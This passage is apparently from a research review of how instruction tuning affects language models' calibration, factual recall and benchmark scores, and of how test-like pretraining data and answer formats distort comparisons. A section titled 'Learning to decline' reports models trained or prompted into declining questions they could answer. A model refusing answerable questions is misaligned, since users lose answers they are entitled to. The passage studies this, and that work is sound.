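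Surface cues are harder to rule out as an explanation. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, their probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, so it was partly detecting which conclusions sounded plausible. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on the model's top answer when it was right, paired with a wrong answer sampled at a very high temperature. Such a probe might learn to prefer clean, ordinary names. The correct answers they added by hand came from a database of clean names, so the probe could have scored them highly for that reason. Adding wrong names from the same database would help rule this out.

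Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. This is good evidence that the probe carries a real but modest signal. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added where it was missing, but this larger gain depends on the added answers, so it is open to the objection about clean names.

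A probe can also detect a model's uncertainty instead of a stored fact. Ye and colleagues report a probe score of 84.3% on things that Olmo 2 7B had seen once, compared with its 53.6% accuracy on the questions. They interpret the gap as a failure of retrieval but warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable. A classifier that separates right answers from wrong ones might only be detecting uncertainty, and a model can be rightly unsure of the wrong answer, "BMW", without having stored the right one, "Volvo Buses". The probe scored much lower, 61% to 64%, on events after the model's release, so exposure to the facts matters. However, that set contains only questions that the models had consistently failed in open form, which weakens the comparison.

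Almost all of this evidence comes from tuned models, so the size of the gap in base models is still unknown. Gekhman and colleagues chose tuned models because those are the ones people use. Villuri and colleagues also tested two base models on their logic task. The smaller one already answered "YES" nearly every time, so tuning hadn't created that tendency. The larger one, with 4 billion parameters, scored 91.4%.

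## What instruction tuning adds and what it takes away

Tuned models give answers in the expected form more reliably than base models do. A stronger claim is that instruction tuning does little else, and almost all of a tuned model's knowledge comes from pretraining. If this is right, a higher score after tuning mostly means that the model is better at stating facts it had already learned. But tuning could also make some of those facts harder to recall, and in some recent comparisons the base model recalled more.

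### The view that tuning teaches form

The best-known version of the claim is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. The team tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model without reinforcement learning, using only 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

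People compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response as good or better in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with human feedback, and in 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can teach a strong base model to respond well. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because a rater can prefer a response for its tone or layout. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that LIMA's tests mostly measured chatbot style, which requires largely cosmetic changes. The hypothesis is also loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that some supporters cite how few examples tuning needs, others how few parameters it must change, and others how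 much prompting alone can do. These are different claims, and none is based on a direct measure of how many facts a model can recall.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured format separately from accuracy. They tuned T5, a small model with 770 million parameters, on hundreds of tasks and tested it on new ones. In the classification tasks, any allowed label counted as correctly formatted. Tuning on one example per task raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 27% to 97%. Exact-match accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, but picking an allowed label at random would have scored 42.6%.

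By the same figures, accuracy among correctly formatted outputs was about 47% before tuning (12.78/27) and 44% after (43/97). Tuning made the model give valid labels far more often without making those labels more accurate. This comparison is rough, since the untuned model may have produced valid labels mainly on the easier tasks. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so tuning on more examples taught the model something beyond the format.

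Kung and Peng also replaced the task descriptions with bare lists of allowed labels, and the resulting models did almost as well. In another test, they trained models on descriptions with wrongly solved examples. The errors made little difference as long as each task had no more than 50 training items.

Format can even change which of two tuned models scores higher. In Kung and Peng's tests, T0 trailed their tuned T5 model by 10 points on the classification tasks, but T0 gave a valid label only 65% of the time. When they restricted both models to the allowed labels, T0 led by 4 points.

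A small model that scores no better than guessing may lack the knowledge to do better. LLaMA 7B, a larger base model, went from 4.4% to 59.2% after similar tuning, well above the guessing score. It still reached 56.6% with the shortened descriptions, so it learned the tasks almost as well without the full ones. The study included no models above 7 billion parameters and no training on human preferences.

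### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, took the idea further by tuning Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 of LIMA's responses without the instructions that went with them. A language model then compared its answers with those of a version with ordinary instruction tuning. The response-only version won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons.

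An older Olmo 7B model gave almost the same result, with 43.7% for the response-only version and 4.7% for the base model. This is useful evidence because Olmo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. Base Llama 2 did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned version for 77.4%. The base model could already match responses to requests, but it assigned even more probability to text that wasn't a response, such as another request. Raising the probability of responses in general was therefore enough to make the model produce the right ones.

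They then wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model's predictions, without changing its weights. One rule gradually raises the probability of stopping, another penalises repetition, and the last adjusts the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. With these crude rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons with the tuned version. The first rule directly addresses the base model's habit of running on after an answer, and none of the three contains any facts.

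Not every kind of training works. Tuning Llama 2 only on poems gave a win rate of 22.9%, but tuning only on chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the base model. The judge rated whole responses and didn't grade factual accuracy, so these experiments support the claim about form much more strongly than the claim that tuning doesn't change what the model knows.

Evidence also suggests that tuning does more than change style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of what tuning had taught and added only that part to a base model. This produced a large share of the gains, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic text, but not all of them. Tuning can also teach new facts, but in a 2024 experiment described by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Knowing but Not Saying*, a model learned facts more slowly when its pretraining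 didn't support them, and learning such facts could make it invent more.

### Steady exam scores and worse calibration

In an early comparison on a large model, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base version of GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the version trained on human feedback averaged 74.0%. Both were given solved examples. A strong base model that can answer with option letters and has examples to copy needs little further help with the form of its answer, so the small difference fits the view that tuning teaches form. OpenAI warned that free-response questions would give a less even comparison, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

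The same report found that tuning had damaged GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80%, about 80 of them should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

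*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer pairs of models, using MMLU questions and the probabilities of the four answer letters. It tested each tuned model with and without the chat template to separate the effect of tuning from that of the template.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, no template | Accuracy, tuned, template | Error, base | Error, tuned, no template | Error, tuned, template |
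|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average of six | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Most of the damage comes from the changed weights, since it remains when the template is absent, and the template adds a little more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own rather than the user's. Moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence rating therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

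Other later work suggests that models can learn to follow instructions without becoming worse calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned only on example responses were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training, which was badly miscalibrated. Next-token training pushes a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies, because matching them minimises its errors. Preference training rewards the favoured response, which doesn't push the probabilities towards those frequencies.

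Tuning can also make a model's repeated answers to a question less useful for spotting errors. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) sampled several answers to each question and tested how well disagreement among them identified the wrong ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, one measure of disagreement scored 0.63 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 0.21 for the tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.51 and 0.38. Methods that sample many answers and keep the most common one may therefore work better on a base model, even if both versions hold the same facts.

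### The instruction tax

In a test like MMLU, the model only has to recognise the right option. Differences can be larger when it has to produce the fact. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found such differences while preparing a competition entry. The competition allowed only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which had to supply facts from memory without search or further training.

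To choose a model, they asked each candidate for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. They tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question, and took the most frequent answer. They tested each pair of models in three ways:

- the base model completed a sentence such as "The area of X is"
- the tuned model answered through its chat template
- the tuned model completed sentences as the base model had

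The chat prompt would be the likely cause if the tuned model did badly only in chat, but its weights would be the more likely cause if it did just as badly when completing sentences. Khalil and Mourad also recorded how often at least one sample contained the right answer. They call this the ceiling because no way of choosing among the samples can beat it.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned in chat |
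|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The tuned versions of the two Gemma 3 models scored about 30 to 40 points lower than the base versions with either prompt. Luck could easily produce a gap of eight points on 100 places, but not one of 29.

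They then built a complete system around the base version of Gemma 3 27B. Its prompt contains solved examples written as statements, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished statement about the place in question. The system samples 64 to 256 continuations and keeps the answers that recur. It scored 0.684 out of 1 across six kinds of fact, including seating capacities, award winners and bordering countries. Their best system for the tuned version, which had its own detailed prompt and extra checking steps, scored 0.568.

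The difference of 0.116 combines the effects of the weights and the method. When Khalil and Mourad ran the same completion system on both versions of each model, the tuned weights scored 0.085 lower for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral-Nemo and the same for Gemma 2 27B. The kind of fact also mattered, and scores seem to have dropped most on exact figures. The base Gemma 3 27B system outscored the tuned one by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on seating capacities, but by only 0.012 on bordering countries.

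### Did the tuned model forget?

Khalil and Mourad take the results for Gemma 3 27B to mean that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". Their main evidence is the lower ceiling, because choosing better among the samples can't recover the right area if it no longer appears in any of them.

Tuning must have changed which figure the model favours for many places, because the score for the most frequent answer fell by about as much as the ceiling did. If tuning had only made the model more confident in the answers it already favoured, the most probable answer would have stayed the same, and that score should not have fallen. Overconfidence might still explain part of the fall in the ceiling. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers will produce fewer different numbers in ten samples, so a correct answer with a small probability is less likely to appear.

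A model can change its preferred answer without forgetting the correct one. The probe experiments on stored and retrievable facts included questions whose correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, even though the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Eight to twelve samples are much weaker evidence that a model has lost a fact. Khalil and Mourad also didn't test whether the tuned model could pick the right area from a list. The tuned Gemma 3 27B did slightly better than its base model on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, though that test covers different facts.

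The prompts also make the two models hard to compare, because no condition gives both the same text in a form that suits both. A bare sentence to complete suits a base model but is unfamiliar to a tuned one, and the chat prompt that suits the tuned model differs from the base model's prompt. Still, the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.59 in chat and 0.58 by completion. If the unfamiliar prompt were the main problem, chat should have raised the score more.

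Picking the best wording also inflates the scores. Khalil and Mourad reported each version's result with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 places that they scored. They acknowledge this and note that it helps a model more if its results vary a lot between wordings. That could favour the tuned model, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 Chat, a tuned model, was more sensitive to wording than its base version. If Gemma 3 is similar, picking the best wording raised the tuned model's score more, and the real gap is larger.

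The complete system has the opposite problem. It relies on answers that recur across samples, and this agreement seems to predict correctness better in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. Some of the 0.085 may come from this difference rather than from extra facts.

The main limit on this conclusion is the small number of models. Both large losses come from Gemma 3, while Gemma 2 27B, a model of the same size from the same developer, lost nothing in the complete system. The problem therefore probably comes from how Google tuned Gemma 3, and Khalil and Mourad say that the loss depends on the tuning process. ListQA even found that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave more accurate lists than its base model.

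Chen and colleagues tested forgetting more directly, although they used a narrower kind of tuning. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions with responses that gave an option and an explanation. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its MMLU scores rose slightly. To rule out differences between the two tests as the cause, they took a set of TriviaQA facts and tested each one with both an open question and a multiple-choice question. The open-question score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while the multiple-choice score barely changed.

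They then examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the tuned model had got wrong. In 77% of them, the tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format for the scorer. With four solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to give the answer in a form the scorer accepted, although some answers were wrong.

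This explanation probably only partly applies to the areas of places. A program can find a number in a wordy reply more easily than it can match a name exactly, and the sentence the model had to complete left little room for extra words. Still, the study shows that a better prompt can retrieve most of the facts even after open recall drops by 20 points.

*InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar split in small tuned models that were trained further on new facts. Their scores on tests of written answers fell sharply and their responses became shorter, but their MMLU scores, measured by probability, hardly changed. Mixing in about 10,000 general instructions, with answers written by the original model, prevented most of the damage. It would be useful to know whether the same remedy protects Gemma 3's recall of areas during instruction tuning.

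### When the winner changes with the prompt

Mathematics is a second case in which base models appear to win, and it shows more clearly how much the testing method can contribute to that result. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The table shows four of the pairs.

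| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

Both Qwen base models outscore their tuned versions by about 30 points without examples, but the tuned versions are slightly ahead when given eight. The tuned Qwen3 14B can evidently solve nearly all these problems, so its 67.0% without examples can't be a measure of that ability.

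The comparison also gave the base models several advantages. The software started each of a base model's 20 attempts with a different likely first token, which produced varied solutions. It sampled tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so a tuned model's 20 attempts were probably nearly identical. Tuned models also had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, whereas a small language model extracted the answers from the base models' free text.

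Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to see whether better sampling could make base models competitive, and they left a test with identical sampling for later. Their results answer their question fairly well, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that base models reason better.

The results also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the tuned Qwen3 14B trailed its base version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, the base version scored higher under one of these graders and the tuned version scored higher under the other.

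The researchers also report large leads for base models on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but that table may contain errors. It lists identical scores in six of seven categories for the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

### Learning to decline

A tuned model can also lose recall points by declining to answer. Developers often want a model to write "I don't know" rather than invent an answer. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), a common method is to ask the model many questions, then train it to answer the ones it got right and decline the others.

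The method treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact, which is often a mistake. If the model has the fact but fails to produce it in the sorting step, the training teaches it to decline a question it might have answered with a better prompt. Models trained this way can become too cautious.

On an ordinary test of recall, the score is then:

score = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those attempted

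Suppose a model attempts every question and gets 60% right. If tuning makes it decline 40% of the questions at random, its score falls to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), although it has lost no facts.

If the model had declined exactly the 40% of questions it would have got wrong, its score would have stayed at 60% and its accuracy on attempted questions would have risen to 100%. So if the score falls while accuracy on attempted questions stays the same, that suggests the model is declining questions it could answer.

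Prompts can also make models decline questions unnecessarily. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models questions about the video game Minecraft and found that telling them to answer only from supplied documents made them decline many answerable questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took two-option questions that models had answered with "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, and repeated the questions without that choice. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about a third of these questions (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always replied that the question had no answer.

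Tuning doesn't always make a model decline more. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed a Llama 3.1 base model through successive stages of tuning. Overall, tuning improved both its accuracy and its ability to decline unanswerable questions, except where a question left out necessary information. But a late stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it worse at declining. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

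The competition that Khalil and Mourad entered, by contrast, gave full marks for an empty reply to a question that had no answer, such as the place of death of a living person. Nearly a fifth of its questions were of this kind. Their base model had not been tuned to decline, so the system used other methods. Some of the solved examples had "none" as the answer, and the system returned an empty reply if no answer recurred often enough. For places of death, it first asked the model 16 times whether the person was alive, and returned an empty reply if all 16 samples agreed that they were. With these additions, the system returned an empty reply to 89% of the questions that had no answer.

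## Instruction data in pretraining and sudden jumps in test scores

Many recent base models have already been trained on instructions, quiz questions and worked answers, which their developers mix into the later part of pretraining. Researchers who compare a base model with its tuned version usually assume that the base model has had no such training. This affects how to interpret a base model's score, and it distorts comparisons between older and newer base models.

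### What a recent base model has already seen

Pretraining now often ends with a shorter stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Chan and colleagues follow the usual convention of treating this stage as part of pretraining, so a model that has been through it still counts as a base model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later generation of Olmo models, lists the full contents of the models' 100-billion-token mid-training mix. About 14% is questions and answers, 6% is instructions and 8% is worked reasoning. These three categories together make up less than half a percent of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in the base model's training. The instructions come from FLAN, a collection of older test and training questions rewritten as requests, and from Tülu 3, a dataset made for instruction tuning.

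The developers removed the chat template from the Tülu 3 data. When they left its special markers in, the base model output them, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 49.4% to 0. They attribute such falls mainly to the scoring program no longer finding the answers. Olmo 3's base models were therefore trained on many conversations, but not in the chat format used with tuned models.

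Other developers go further. The mid-training in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is instruction tuning under another name. Its data consists of instructions and responses, including training questions from GSM8K and other tests used later, and the training counts only errors in the response. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into pairs of instructions and answers and pretrains 1.8-billion-parameter models on them.

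Even a small share of instruction data may make a difference. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that adding about 1% instruction data greatly reduces the tuning a model needs later. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model that fills in hidden words and can recognise multiple-choice questions without tuning. The paper attributes this ability to instruction data, which made up 2.5% of the model's training mix.

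According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data. The company therefore released two base versions of its 400-billion-parameter model: the usual one, trained on 17 trillion tokens, and TrueBase, an earlier copy from the same run, trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. TrueBase is useful for studying what pretraining alone produces, but comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because the usual one was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens.

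Instruction data might also explain an earlier result about choosing letters. On the colour task, where the prompt contains the answer, the original Olmo 7B base model averaged 75% and the finished Olmo 1.7 scored 99%. Olmo 1.7's developers had added instruction data to its pretraining, but they also made other changes.

### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this practice affects comparisons between base models. They define training on the test task as using data of the same kind as a test, such as multiple-choice questions, but not necessarily the test's own items. Their definition also includes choosing pretraining data by its effect on test scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. They regard all this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike leaking test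 items into the training data.

They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They then divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices around that time. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is a model's accuracy.
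- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this is about 8.4 × 10²² operations.
- cₑ is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance.
- α is how quickly accuracy rises with log C after that point.
- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
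- r is the chance level.
- ε is the variation that the formula doesn't explain.

θ, the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same compute, was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K. If an older model scores 40% on MMLU, the formula predicts about 47% for a newer one with the same compute. Using a single θ is a simplification because it gives newer models the same lead at every size, but the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

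Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. After tuning, newer models no longer had a significant lead on either test, and their estimated lead on MMLU was −0.5 points. Older models gained far more, often rising from chance.

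They also reproduced the lead artificially by tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the untuned originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and tuning both groups removed the lead again.

A separate test measured how well a program could tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and accuracy. The program was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were tuned on 64,000 examples, it was right only about 52% of the time with either benchmark.

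The date itself doesn't seem essential. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Tuning the models equally removed that lead too.

### The same questions in another format

The newer models might have memorised MMLU questions, known more facts, or simply been better at choosing letters. These results don't show which, but changing the format helps to distinguish these explanations.

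ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, under which newer models had no significant lead on either test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in letter format, newer models had a large lead, roughly the size of their lead on MMLU. Tuning every model on multiple-choice questions removed the lead in letter format.

They also did the reverse with MMLU, switching it to cloze scoring, and the newer models' lead became small and was no longer significant. If these models had memorised the questions or known many more of the facts, some of that lead should have remained. They conclude that MMLU in its usual form measures both knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions, and that the newer models were ahead mostly in that skill.

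Cloze scoring can miss real differences between strong models, as it did for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, so this check alone isn't decisive. The tuning experiment used the letter format, which doesn't have that weakness, and it also showed no lead. The two checks together are much more convincing than either alone.

### Pythia and Qwen 1.5

Untuned models' scores can be misleading because their pretraining data differ. EleutherAI, a research group, trained the Pythia models on the Pile, a curated collection of text that probably contains little test-like material, while Alibaba explicitly included instructions in the pretraining data of Qwen 1.5.

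Before tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance, so making Pythia larger seemed to bring no benefit. Qwen 1.5 scored higher than both Pythia and Llama 2 at comparable compute. After tuning, scores rose with compute in all three families, and models with comparable compute scored about the same regardless of family.

Pythia 12B and Qwen 1.5 1.8B are useful to compare because they were trained with similar amounts of compute, about 2.2 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²² operations. The adjusted results suggest that Pythia had learned about as much as a Qwen model trained with similar compute, but that its untuned test score didn't reflect this.

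Equal tuning also reordered the full list of 56 models. The average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places. Equal tuning also cut the apparent progress since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute to about a sixth of its original size.

The newer models are still useful. After tuning, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters and costs much more to run.

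Among 36 instruction-tuned chatbots, newer ones also scored higher until all were given the same extra tuning, though their lead was smaller than among base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers tuned early chatbots to please users rather than to do well on tests. So even models that are all described as "instruction-tuned" may have had different amounts of practice for a test.

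### Why scores seem to jump

As models grow, their scores on some tests stay at chance and then rise quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known account of this, in which Wei and colleagues (2022) called abilities that appear this way emergent. Sudden jumps would make it hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

The jump may come from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with scale but the test counts a success only above a threshold. Exact-match scoring can have a similar effect. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the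 time. This rises to 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9.

This doesn't work well for MMLU, where the answer is one letter. To test the idea, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for the four options, so lower is better. A model that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75, and one that gives the right letter 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. The Brier score changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations.

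The same happened with ARC and HellaSwag in letter format. Under cloze scoring, neither test showed a jump, even though the metric was ordinary accuracy, so the format seems to matter more than the metric on these tests.

The formula for symbol binding, b·k + (1 − b)/n, helps to explain why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge (k) grows steadily across four model sizes but binding (b) appears suddenly:

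| Model size | k | b | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35% | 0 | 25% |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 25% |
| Third | 45% | 0.9 | 43% |
| Largest | 50% | 1 | 50% |

The score rises by 18 points between the second and third model sizes, while knowledge rises by only 5. A continuous metric wouldn't smooth out this jump, because a model that can't bind answers to letters also gives the letters probabilities that have little to do with the answer it favours.

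If scores jump because models acquire the missing skill, teaching it to smaller models should make scores rise with less compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tuned the older models and tested them at several points during tuning. Before tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² training operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M, which is about 17 times less compute.

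Scores also became much more predictable. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before tuning and 95% after it. GSM8K showed the same pattern. The metric was accuracy throughout, so changing it can't account for any of this.

### When the jump is real

Some jumps reflect a sudden change inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal states.

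In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size, each with a different random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the right next token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

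They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it. This closed the performance gap, so the model had apparently been missing those patterns and little else. Choosing a letter also depends on a few attention heads in each layer, and a model might well learn it just as abruptly, though Baherwani and colleagues didn't test multiple-choice questions.

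A model can also seem to learn a fact earlier or later depending on the test format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracked the same set of facts through one model's training. The model could typically complete a sentence with the right fact at about step 70,000, answer an open question about it at 85,000 and answer a multiple-choice question about it at 99,000. It could not judge whether statements of the facts were true until the last stage of pretraining.

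### Predicting a jump by tuning smaller models

If tuning moves the take-off point to weaker models, it might also reveal where an untuned model will take off. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried this with OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss, L, which falls as it gets better at predicting text, and described its test score as:

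score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the chance level, E is the loss at which scores take off, and A is how quickly they rise afterwards. Tuning on more examples raised E, which means that weaker models took off. Snell and colleagues modelled this shift as:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To predict when a model's test score will jump with few-shot prompting alone, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

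They fitted the formula using only copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance without tuning, and checked its predictions against the two larger models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true take-off point.

They also checked how early they could make a successful prediction. The table shows how much more compute went into the first model past the take-off point than into the best model they needed for the prediction.

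| Test | Compute ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is useful but fairly short notice, given how quickly developers increase compute. Some of the evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues tuned the models on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions, which cover the same subjects. On GSM8K, an earlier prediction succeeded but a later one narrowly failed.

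They used the same method to predict that Llama 2 would start solving problems from APPS, a difficult programming test, at about 325 billion parameters. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

Snell and colleagues say they don't know why tuning moves the take-off point. Tuning might bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one. The effect of extra examples doesn't settle this, because a weaker model could need more examples in either case.

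### Limits of the causal argument

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can't observe how much data resembling a test task went into a model's pretraining, because developers rarely publish their data. They assume that tuning a model on such data afterwards has much the same effect as including it in pretraining. They also assume that they tuned every model enough for differences in pretraining exposure to stop mattering.

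On these assumptions, they attribute 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K to training on the test task. Their estimates for all other causes are −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The standard error is 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so a real lead of up to about 6 points on GSM8K would still be compatible with the data.

The result also means something different for each test. A hundred thousand questions from other tests can't teach a model much of the law or medicine in MMLU, so they probably teach mostly skill at the format. But 600,000 worked solutions can teach a good deal of mathematics, and newer models may have learned the same mathematics in pretraining. If so, their lead on GSM8K came partly from the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

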